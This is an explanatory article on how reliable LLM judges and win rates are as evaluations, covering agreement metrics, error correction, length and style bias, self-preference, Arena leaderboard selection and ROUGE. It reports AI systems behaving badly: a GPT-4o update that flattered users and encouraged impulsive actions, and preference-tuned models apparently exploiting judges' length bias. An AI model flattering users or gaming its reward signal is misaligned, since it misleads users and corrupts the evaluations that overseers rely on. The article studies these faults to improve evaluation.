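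A likely reason for the narrow range on MT-Bench is that its labels are preferences, on which people often disagree, so even an excellent judge cannot get near 1. JudgeBench's labels are based on right answers. An evaluator whose prompts have right answers should choose a judge using labels of that kind, because good agreement on MT-Bench does not guarantee that a judge can pick out the right answer. The low scores may be somewhat pessimistic, because the researchers switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning in the models that offer it, to keep the judges comparable.

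Some judges were highly repeatable but still biased by the order of the replies. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for agreement with itself across identical runs, where 1 is perfect, yet swapping the replies changed 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988, and swapping changed 12% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 22% on JudgeBench. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among the strongest judges, swapping changed 4% or less on both benchmarks.

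The share of changed verdicts is safer to use than the paper's measure of position bias, which is the distance between 50% and the share of wins for the reply in position A. Without ties, that distance cannot be more than half the share of changed verdicts. The paper reports 0.192 and 0.189 for Qwen, so ties or a step the paper doesn't describe must affect one of the two figures.

### Two results that need a second look

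Norman and colleagues' most prominent claim is about the large gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. That gap seems to come mostly from how ties are treated, and two comparisons support this explanation. At a chance level of one third, a kappa of 0.48 requires a raw agreement of 65%, almost exactly what Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties counted. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the two measures are consistent. Gemini's raw agreement of 0.956 implies a kappa of 0.91, and the paper reports 0.90.

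The kappas are believable as measures of agreement when ties are counted. In practice, a report on a judge should give both figures twice, once with ties and once without.

For each judge, the researchers also correlated the difference in length between replies A and B with the verdict. Every correlation was below 0.011, and they conclude that a preference for long replies has become a much smaller problem, at least under their judging prompt.

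That conclusion depends on how the software calculates the length difference after the replies swap positions, which the paper does not describe. Suppose a judge picks the longer reply in both orders, and that reply is labelled A at first and B after the swap. If the software recalculates the difference, both results show a preference for length. If it keeps the original difference, the results cancel exactly, and a judge that always chose the longer reply would score zero for length preference.

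The results look more like opposing effects cancelling out than like indifference to length. In a sample this size, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of 0.014 or more even for a judge with no length preference, and all 21 judges came in lower. They judged the same pairs, however, so their results are not independent. If better answers tend to be longer, even an unbiased judge should show some positive correlation, so a large correlation would not have proved bias. A more informative check is whether the judge picks the longer reply more often than people do on the same pairs.

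### Conversations where agreement is low

MT-Bench consists of questions to an assistant. JUDGE-BENCH, a separate study by Bavaresco and colleagues (2025) that Norman and colleagues cite, ran 11 judges on 20 language tasks. It recommends checking a judge against people's labels for the particular task before using it. Three studies from 2026 show how much difference the task can make.

Samanta, Shohan and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Agents, Biased Judges*, generated casual conversations among three characters on topics such as hobbies or planning an imaginary heist. Each conversation came from one of six models. Eight graduate students and three judges then compared pairs of conversations, with the judges seeing both orders. Over 319 comparisons, kappa between people and judges was 0.11 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.14 for GPT-5.2 and 0.18 for Gemini 3 Flash. Between two people it was 0.29, and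 between two judges 0.68. (Six models and ten topics give only 150 distinct pairs, a number that the paper also uses, so 319 is probably the number of human verdicts.)

Ties explain some of the low agreement. The judges almost never called a tie, although the prompt allowed it. People did in 21% of comparisons, so a judge that never calls a tie can agree with them at most 79% of the time. But leaving out the comparisons people called ties raises agreement from 46–49% to 58–62%, still far below the 85% on MT-Bench.

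The effect on win rates was large. People gave GPT-5.1's conversations a win rate of 44%, while the judges gave them 86%, 96% and 100%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because ties don't count as wins, which brings people's average win rate across the six models down from 50% to 39%. If ties counted as half a win, GPT-5.1's win rate from people would be roughly 54%, still more than 30 points below the lowest of the judges' figures.

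Two further experiments suggest that the judges were responding to the style of single lines. When the researchers replaced Llama with GPT-5.1 for one of three characters, the judges preferred the mixed conversation on all ten topics. People were split, with 38% for the mixed version, 33% for the original and 29% ties. The researchers also randomly shuffled the lines of GPT-5.1's conversations and compared the results with intact conversations from Qwen 3 30B. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 chose the shuffled version every time. This result is weaker evidence than it seems because people liked Qwen least of the models, but lines in random order barely form a conversation. Samanta, Shohan and colleagues report in *Style over Substance* that the judges did detect some faults in content, such as extreme drift from the topic.

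In emotional support, how well LLM judges agree with people depends on the quality being rated. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, had three raters with psychiatric training score responses to 1,000 single messages from people seeking help. Four LLM judges scored the same responses, on seven qualities from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the scores for each responding model and measured how consistently judges and people separated the models, ignoring any constant difference in how generously they scored. Consistency ranged from 0.85 to 0.95 for guidance and from 0.26 to 0.69 for safety, and one judge, o4-mini, had both the highest figure for guidance and the lowest for safety.

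The judges' safety scores were a poor basis for ranking the models, but the judges may still be able to recognise an unsafe reply. People's average safety scores for the nine models ran only from 4.46 to 4.96, against 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance, and small errors can change the order of models that are so close. All four judges also scored empathy 0.6 to 0.8 points higher than people did. If the excess is the same for every model, it doesn't affect the difference between two models' scores, but it would make many responses wrongly pass a fixed mark.

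A deployed judge can also miss faults because of the software around it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes how a company examined its own agent for taking food and drink orders. In one batch of test conversations, human reviewers found nine recurring faults, and the automatic check caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged nothing, while reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Many of the faults were visible only across several turns. For example, a customer puts milk drinks in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy, and then asks to confirm the order.

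The zero mostly reflects the software around the judge model. In 220 conversations the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of them described problems with the cart or with confirming an order. But its grading form had only three headings, and 113 of those 114 notes ended up under "brand voice". The check that could block a release didn't use the grades and failed only when the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. The notes show that the judge model could describe such faults, although the researchers did not match each note with a defect confirmed by a reviewer. An evaluator has to validate the final number as the product of the whole system, including the prompt, the grading form, the parser and the rule for combining verdicts.

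### When people disagree

All of these comparisons treat human verdicts as correct, which is a mistake when a question has a right answer. People may prefer a confident wrong reply, so the label should come from checking the answer. Defect labels should also come from checking, but each reviewer may miss some defects. When two annotators at the ordering company independently read 80 conversations, one reported defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Raw agreement was 90% and kappa was 0.61. Either annotator's labels alone would have been an incomplete standard for the judge, and combining their findings after discussion would be better.

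When people compare two replies, there may be no right answer. Suppose that on every prompt 60% of users prefer the tuned model's reply and 40% prefer the baseline's. The tuned model's true win rate is 60% if the evaluator wants its share of users' choices, but 100% if the evaluator wants the share of prompts on which most users prefer it. A judge that always picked the majority's favourite would give a win rate of 100% and still disagree with 40% of individual votes.

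A win rate can estimate how often a randomly chosen person prefers a model's response, or the share of prompts on which most people prefer it. Both are reasonable, but they need different human labels. Single votes from randomly chosen people can estimate the first. The second needs several votes per prompt to establish the majority, and prompts without a clear majority should count as ties. An evaluator has to choose between them before calculating the judge's error rates, because the same judge can agree poorly with single votes and very well with majorities.

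Kappa can be expected to be lower when people disagree with each other, but that doesn't make every low kappa acceptable. In the study of social conversations, people agreed weakly with each other and even more weakly with the judges. Agreement between two people isn't an upper limit on how well a judge can agree with people, as the example of votes for A, A and B showed. A judge that captured the tastes people share could have scored above 0.29.

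### Validating a judge on labelled pairs

The evaluator draws prompts at random from the evaluation set. For each prompt, people see the evaluated model's reply and the baseline's in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. They choose between the replies under the same rule for ties as the judge. At least two people should vote on each of some of the prompts, so that the evaluator can report how much people agree with each other. The judge then compares all the same pairs of replies, exactly as it will in the full evaluation.

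Suppose people label 200 pairs and nobody calls a tie.

| | Judge prefers tuned model | Judge prefers baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer tuned model | 102 | 18 | 120 |
| People prefer baseline | 12 | 68 | 80 |

The judge agrees with people on 170 of 200 comparisons, or 85%, and kappa is 0.69. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful for correcting a win rate. *Sensitivity* is the share of the tuned model's wins, as decided by people, that the judge also awards to it, here 102/120 = 0.85. *Specificity* is the same share for the baseline's wins, here 68/80 = 0.85. When the two are equal, the judge makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate. If specificity is lower than sensitivity, the judge too often awards the baseline's wins to the tuned model.

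Measuring a sensitivity near 0.85 to within five percentage points takes about 200 pairs on which people preferred the tuned model. Measuring specificity takes about another 200 on which they preferred the baseline, so the sample in the table is somewhat small.

### Correcting the win rate

Let $p$ be the true win rate, $s_e$ the sensitivity and $s_p$ the specificity. The judge awards the tuned model a share $s_e$ of its true wins and, by mistake, a share $1-s_p$ of the baseline's. The observed win rate $q$ is therefore

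$$q = p\,s_e + (1-p)(1-s_p)$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q + s_p - 1}{s_e + s_p - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With an observed win rate of 60% and sensitivity and specificity both at 0.85, the true win rate is 0.45/0.70, or 64%. If specificity is only 0.65, the true win rate is 0.25/0.50, or 50%, which is a tie. An evaluator can't distinguish these cases from raw agreement alone, because it combines the two kinds of error.

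The formula breaks down when sensitivity and specificity add up to nearly 1, because the judge's verdicts are then almost unrelated to people's and the denominator approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the automatic check reports no defects, the corrected rate is zero or an impossible negative value, however many defects there are. If the check reports a 10% defect rate and its sensitivity is 0.2, the corrected rate is 50% with a specificity of 1 and 33% with a specificity of 0.95, so a small error in specificity can change the corrected rate substantially.

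The corrected win rate is less certain than the observed one, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. If the judge rates $n$ prompts, and a separate labelled sample has $m_1$ pairs on which people prefer the tuned model and $m_0$ on which they prefer the baseline, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s_e+s_p-1)^2}\left(\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{p^2 s_e(1-s_e)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-p)^2 s_p(1-s_p)}{m_0}\right)$$

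The table below applies this to the 200 labelled pairs and an observed win rate of 60%, and shows two other ways to use the same labels.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin, 500 judged prompts | 95% margin, 5,000 judged prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 60% | ±4.3 points | ±1.4 points |
| Judge, corrected with the formula | 64% | ±9.4 points | ±7.4 points |
| The 200 human verdicts alone | 60% | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |
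| Judge plus average human difference | 63% | ±6.9 points | ±5.5 points |

The uncorrected judge has the narrowest margin of error, but its interval is for the win rate according to the judge, not according to people. The correction formula gives a wider margin than using the 200 human verdicts directly. When the true win rate is near 50%, the corrected figure can be more precise than the human sample behind it only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both above about 0.85, however many extra prompts it judges.

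The last row uses a simpler correction. On the 200 labelled pairs, people gave the tuned model 60% and the judge gave it 57%, so the evaluator adds the 3-point difference to the judge's 60% on the other prompts. This method also handles ties, because each verdict can score 1, ½ or 0, whereas the formula works only for verdicts with two outcomes. If the labelled pairs come from the set of judged prompts, a bootstrap that redraws prompts together with their labels gives a suitable interval for either correction.

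The Rogan–Gladen formula has only very recently been applied to language-model judges. Zhang and colleagues cite two 2026 papers on this use, by Chen and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their own calculation is only a rough illustration, because they had not measured specificity and had calculated sensitivity by counting recurring faults instead of single turns.

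The formula is most useful when one labelled sample can serve many evaluations, such as a series of training checkpoints. That only works if the judge's error rates stay the same, and preference tuning can change them. Suppose people prefer the starting model's replies to the baseline's 50% of the time, and the same is true of the tuned model's. On the starting model's replies, the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85, so it reports 50%. On the tuned model's replies, its specificity falls to 0.80, perhaps because it favours the new style, and it reports 52.5%, a false gain of 2.5 points. Correcting both results with labels from only the starting model's replies would increase the false gain to 3.6 points. The labelled sample therefore has to include replies from both models, so that error rates can be estimated separately for each.

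## What dialogue win rates reward wrongly

Human labels can correct win rates from a judge model without showing why the judge was wrong. The cause matters because preference tuning can amplify whatever the judge wrongly rewards, such as length, formatting or a familiar style. Replacing the judge with human voters avoids some of these faults but introduces others.

### Length

Asking for more detail can raise a win rate as much as switching to a better model. Dubois and colleagues had six models answer the AlpacaEval instructions in three ways: as usual, as concisely as possible while keeping all the necessary information, and with as much detail as possible. The judge compared each reply with GPT-4 Turbo's usual one. Results for five of the models are shown here.

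| Evaluated model | Concise: plain | Concise: length-controlled | Usual: plain | Usual: length-controlled | Detailed: plain | Detailed: length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
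| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 15.8% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 22.0% |

Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 are level on the plain win rate when both answer as usual, but Claude leads by almost 9 points when Claude alone is asked for detail.

The length-controlled figures estimate what the win rate would be if both replies were equally long. They come from a logistic regression fitted to the judge's verdicts:

$$\Pr(m \text{ beats } b) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m-\theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta_x}{s} + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

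Here $m$ is the evaluated model, $b$ is the baseline and $x$ is the prompt. The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-u})$, turns any number $u$ into a probability.

The model term, $\theta_m-\theta_b$, is the evaluated model's general advantage, whatever the prompt or the length of the replies.

In the length term, $\Delta_x$ is how much longer the evaluated model's reply is, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. A reply that is one standard deviation longer counts as 0.76, two standard deviations as 0.96, and no reply can count for more than 1. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly the verdicts vary with length for this model.

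The instruction term accounts for some prompts being harder for the baseline than others. The difficulty $\gamma_x$ is the same for every evaluated model, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ measures how much model $m$'s advantage depends on it. Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties once, using all the models, and then fit the other coefficients separately for each model. Adding a model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change the existing scores.

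To get the corrected win rate, the evaluator sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all $N$ prompts:

$$\text{win rate}_{LC} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_x \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Suppose that on one prompt the model term is 0.2, $\phi$ is 0.8, the instruction term is zero and the evaluated model's reply is one standard deviation longer. The regression predicts a 69% probability of a win, compared with 55% without the length term.

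The correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Across the models, the standard deviation of win rates over the three kinds of prompt fell from 25% to 10% of the mean. But Claude 2.1's range shrank only from 15.2 to 12.1 percentage points, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew from 5.4 to 6.2. Some of the remaining variation may be legitimate, because asking a model to be brief can also remove useful content.

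Length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The comparison used 38 models and had a bootstrap p-value of 0.07, so the improvement is likely but not firmly established. Arena voters may also prefer long replies, so a high correlation with their votes doesn't prove that length control removed the length bias.

Open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback lost most from the correction for length. One preference-tuned Mistral model fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose replies were less than half as long, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with open models having exploited the length bias. Such exploitation could be unintentional if the preference labels used in training favoured long replies.

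A correction for length can be gamed too. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's replies to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. This made the poor results look like an effect of shortness. The plain win rate was 3.7%, but an early version of the correction raised it to 25.9%. Penalising large values of $\phi$ lowered it to 12.2%. Other researchers have topped these benchmarks by giving every prompt the same irrelevant reply.

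The estimate is also less reliable when one model nearly always writes longer responses than the other. Few pairs are then similar in length, so the regression has to extrapolate to estimate the result at equal length.

### When a longer reply is better

One objection to length control is that some replies are longer because they are more complete. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separated padding from completeness. In 50 pairs, one reply was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. In another 25, one reply was complete and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length.

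All five judges tested chose the full reply over the truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases, but they differed on padding. The share of verdicts for the padded reply minus the share for the original was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With 50 pairs, the margin of error could be as large as 0.28, so the results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are compatible with no preference.

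The length-controlled regression adjusts for the difference in length regardless of what the extra text contains. If tuning teaches a model to include a necessary warning or a missing step, its replies get longer and the correction may remove part of a real gain. The corrected win rate is useful for checking whether length could explain a result, but it doesn't necessarily reflect what users want better than the uncorrected rate does.

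An evaluator should report win rates before and after correcting for length, along with the average length of each model's replies. If the gain disappears after correction, people can read a sample of the longer replies and decide whether the extra text is useful. This helps even with recent judges, because the near-zero length correlations that Norman and colleagues reported in 2026 may come from opposing effects cancelling out.

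### Formatting and polish

Formatting can sway a judge even when the content is identical. Soumik also paired plain prose with the same content in markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold text. On 30 of these pairs, two people preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average. Four of the five judges preferred it between 73% and 97% of the time, while GPT-4o was close to people at 53%. Two annotators are too few to estimate the human rate precisely, but that alone can't explain the largest gaps.

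Regression can correct for formatting in the same way as for length. Chatbot Arena's operators have applied this idea to human votes since 2024, under the name *style control*. They add measurable differences between the two replies to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_A-\theta_B+\sum_k \phi_k d_k\right)$$

Each $d_k$ is a difference in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, lists or bold phrases, and $\phi_k$ is that feature's average effect on votes. The strengths $\theta$ then estimate how the models would compare if their replies matched on those features. Unlike in AlpacaEval, all models share the same coefficients.

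Style control corrects only for the features someone has chosen to count. Counts of lists and headings don't capture flattery or false confidence, and they don't distinguish a list that makes instructions easier to follow from a decorative one.

Another remedy is to tell the judge to ignore presentation, but this can also make it miss real differences. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested this in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, using questions answered with sources. They took pairs of replies with the same content and added source titles, citation markers and similar material to one reply in each pair. The judges could call a tie, which was the right verdict. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the reply with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Source labels had more influence than added text, so extra length didn't explain the effect.

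The researchers also wrote 100 pairs in which both replies reached the right answer, but one reply had citations and omitted or weakened a necessary step in the reasoning. Two annotators both preferred the other reply, which was complete and plain, in 91 of the pairs. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete reply every time. With the strictest instruction to ignore presentation, GPT-5.5 chose it in 2% of cases and Claude in 11%, and nearly all the other verdicts were ties. With a milder prompt, which told the judge to put correctness first, Claude chose it in 71.5% of cases and DeepSeek in 79%.

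In these tests, citations decided the result when the replies were about equally good, but they didn't outweigh a moderate difference in quality. The strict instruction removed this bias from the equal pairs, but it also produced ties when one reply was better. Since ties usually count as half a win, such a prompt would pull a better model's win rate towards 50%. Tests of a debiasing prompt therefore need pairs with a known difference in quality as well as equal pairs.

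A two-step method kept more of the useful signal. The first call removed the citation display and recorded the answer, its reasoning and any missing support, and the second compared those records. The three commercial judges then chose the better reply in at least 97% of cases. The method cost five to six times as much as a single call, and the first call did some of the judging by noting missing support.

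Judges can also prefer a polished reply to a correct one. LLMBar is a set of pairs in which one reply is clearly better but the other has superficially attractive features. On about 200 of these pairs, Soumik's five judges chose the better reply between 66.5% and 83.5% of the time. Asking for step-by-step analysis raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74% to 87% but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 83.5%. The newer commercial judges that Zhao and colleagues tested chose the right answer over an obviously wrong one at least 93% of the time, even when the wrong one came with citations. The two studies used different pairs, so these figures don't measure progress between generations of judges.

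### Judges related to the evaluated model

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own replies more highly than people do. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) gives an example in which a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave one, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's reply, but GPT-4, as judge, preferred its own.

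Earlier studies often concentrated on summaries or translation. Wataoka and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena and defined self-preference as the difference between two rates:

$$\Pr(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{people prefer own}) - \Pr(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{people prefer other})$$

GPT-4 agreed with 1,852 of the 1,960 votes for its own replies (94.5%), but with only 118 of the 278 votes against them (42.5%). The difference between these rates gives it a self-preference score of 0.520, the highest of eight models.

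The score of 0.520 is weaker evidence of self-preference than it appears. People preferred GPT-4's reply in 88% of these pairs, and single votes are noisy. Suppose GPT-4's reply really is better on 95% of prompts, and voters pick the worse reply 10% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 32% of the votes against it, and the difference would give a self-preference score of 0.67. A strong model can therefore get a high score without favouring itself. Running an unrelated judge on the same pairs would show how much of the 0.520 is self-preference.

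Dubois and colleagues' results allow that kind of comparison. Three judges rated the same models against GPT-4 Turbo, with length control.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus's win rate | Mistral Large's win rate | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 7.7 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 15.1 points |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 2.0 points |

Each of the other two judges shifted the gap by 6 or 7 points in its own favour compared with GPT-4 Turbo. All three still ranked the five models tested in the same order, because most gaps were larger than that. Preference tuning may produce a gain of only a few points, so a shift of this size could hide that gain or create an apparent one.

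Judges may prefer their own replies because the text is familiar. Wataoka and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. They had both perplexities and matching human votes for six open models. Most of these models favoured low-perplexity replies, and four did so more strongly than people. For four of the six, the pattern was much the same whether or not the judge had written the reply. If this explanation is right, a judge may also favour other models from its family, or models trained on its outputs, because their writing is predictable to it. The explanation is untested for GPT-4, which had the highest self-preference score, because its perplexities weren't available.

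The overlap is most direct when the model was trained on the judge's own preferences. Researchers call a related problem *preference leakage*, in which a judge favours models trained on data from itself or a closely related model. Suppose people don't care whether a reply ends with a summary, but the judge picks the reply with a summary 70% of the time. If the judge also labels the training pairs, the tuned model may learn to add summaries. If it adds them on half the prompts, the baseline never does and the replies are otherwise equally good, the tuned model's win rate is 60%, compared with 50% if people were judging. Swapping the order of the replies or adding more prompts wouldn't reveal the difference.

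The final judge should therefore come from a different family from the model that supplied the preference labels or example replies, and it shouldn't have been used to choose the checkpoint. Wataoka and colleagues also suggest combining several judges and giving less weight to any judge for which a reply is especially predictable, though they didn't test this. Several judges can still share a bias. In Samanta and colleagues' study of social conversations, the judges agreed with each other far more than with people. Having people label a sample of the tuned model's own replies is a more direct check.

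### User approval and flattery

People can reward the wrong thing too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before release, the update generally did well on fixed sets of prompts. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

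One of the changes had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's A/B tests also use those ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the favourable result partly measured something that training had been designed to increase. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI gave no figures for how much users liked the update or how much each change contributed.

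OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results were good. Evaluators who use win rates can also test for flattery by writing prompts in which the user makes a false claim or proposes a bad plan, then scoring whether the reply corrects it. Such tests find only the faults that someone thought to look for, which is a reason to take vague complaints from experienced testers seriously.

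### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Votes can also mislead when a developer chooses which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million Chatbot Arena comparisons involving 243 models and found that some developers could test several versions privately and publish only the best one's score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also submits models to the Arena.

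The best score among several versions tends to be too high, even if the versions are equally good. If the scores have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of two is on average $0.56\sigma$ too high, the best of ten $1.54\sigma$ and the best of 27 about $2\sigma$.

To test this on the real site, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

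LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed the size of the effect. It noted that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference between their scores was within the expected error. That is correct, but publishing only the higher score would still be biased. The response also said that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024.

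LMArena's operators have a stronger case against the simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The paper puts the benefit of private testing at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose. LMArena put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation for evenly matched models gives about 14 points from noise alone, so LMArena's figure is plausible. On the Arena's scale, 11 points corresponds to a win rate of 51.6% and 100 points to 64%.

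The operators added that the bias fades as new votes arrive. They promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes after release, if the developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. Waiting for these votes removes the bias completely only if the score excludes votes from before release. A score that combines 3,000 earlier votes with 2,000 new ones keeps about 60% of the original bias. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected that the operators' first replies on social media had ignored the main issue, which was that developers could keep the other versions' scores secret.

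Collecting new votes corrects for a version's lucky score, but not for the developer's choice of the version that best suits Arena voters. LMArena regards helping developers find their best model as a benefit, which it is if the model's eventual users want the same things as those voters.

Yang and Chen's *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) shows that the number of hidden attempts a published lead could survive depends on how similar the hidden versions' scores are. Near-copies tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so trying more of them adds little chance of a lucky score. In their examples, 27 related versions call for the same caution as 5 to 19 independent ones. To be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the lead then has to be roughly 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors, compared with 1.64 for a single version. An outsider can't measure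 how similar the hidden versions are, so the method gives a range of answers.

Many leads are too small to show which model is better, even when no team has hidden its other attempts. Yang and Chen checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses benchmark scores instead of votes, and found statistical support for the order of only three pairs. A team that tries several versions of a model can avoid selection bias by using one set of prompts to choose a version and another to measure the win rate it reports.

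Access to the Arena's data is also an advantage. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025.

To measure the effect of Arena data, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of that data in the training mix. The model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, stayed between 64.4% and 66.5%.

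LMArena replied that Arena-Hard uses a model as judge, so the experiment doesn't show a gain in human votes. But it does show that a judge-based win rate can double when the training data resembles the test. The improvement may still be real even though MMLU scores stayed flat, because a model can become better at conversation without knowing more. To find out whether it helps other users, an evaluator needs to collect prompts from a different source, remove any that closely match the training data, and test the model on the rest.

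## Scoring summaries by word overlap with ROUGE

In *ROUGE*, Lin (2004) proposed scoring summaries by their word overlap with a reference summary instead of having people score them. At the time, even a simple manual evaluation for the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of summarisation contests, would have taken over 3,000 hours.

ROUGE became nearly universal in summarisation research. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), every paper that introduced a summarisation model at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2021 reported ROUGE, and 69% used no other metric. *References Matter* found ROUGE in 79% of summarisation papers at three conferences in 2023 and 2024, including some papers with no experiments in the sample.

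### Counting the overlap

An *n-gram* is a run of $n$ consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. If $c(g)$ is the number of times the n-gram $g$ occurs in a text, then with a single reference

$$\text{ROUGE-N recall} = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(c_{\text{candidate}}(g),\ c_{\text{reference}}(g)\big)}{\sum_g c_{\text{reference}}(g)}$$

The minimum stops a candidate summary from raising its score by repeating a matching word. Lin's original score was this recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate also contains. *Precision* has the same numerator but divides by the number of n-grams in the candidate. Most papers now report F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.

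ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. For a reference of $m$ words and a candidate of $n$ words,

$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{m},\qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{n},\qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)RP}{R+\beta^2P}$$

At DUC, $\beta$ was so large that only recall counted. Setting $\beta=1$ gives F1.

Lin illustrates what ROUGE-L adds using the reference sentence "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share three words and one adjacent word pair with it, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 give them the same scores. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75. It gives the second 0.5 because only "the gunman" is still in order, though this is still a generous score for a summary that reverses who died.

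When summaries have several sentences, ROUGE-L compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence and counts the reference words that appear in at least one of the longest common subsequences. Suppose the reference sentence is A B C D E and the candidate sentences are A B F G H and A C H I E. The longest common subsequences are A B and A C E, so four of the five reference words count.

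### A false summary with a high score

Suppose the reference is "the council rejected the plan after protests".

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the council approved the plan after protests" (false) | 6/7 = 0.86 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| "following demonstrations councillors voted the proposal down" (true) | 1/7 = 0.14 | 0/6 = 0 | 1/7 = 0.14 |

All three texts have seven words, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. The false summary misses one word of the reference and the two word pairs containing it. The true summary matches only "the". Ignoring common words such as "the" and "after" still leaves the false summary with a ROUGE-1 score of 0.75 and the true one with 0. Stemming, which reduces words to a root so that "killed" matches "kill", doesn't help either, because "council" and "councillor" have different stems.

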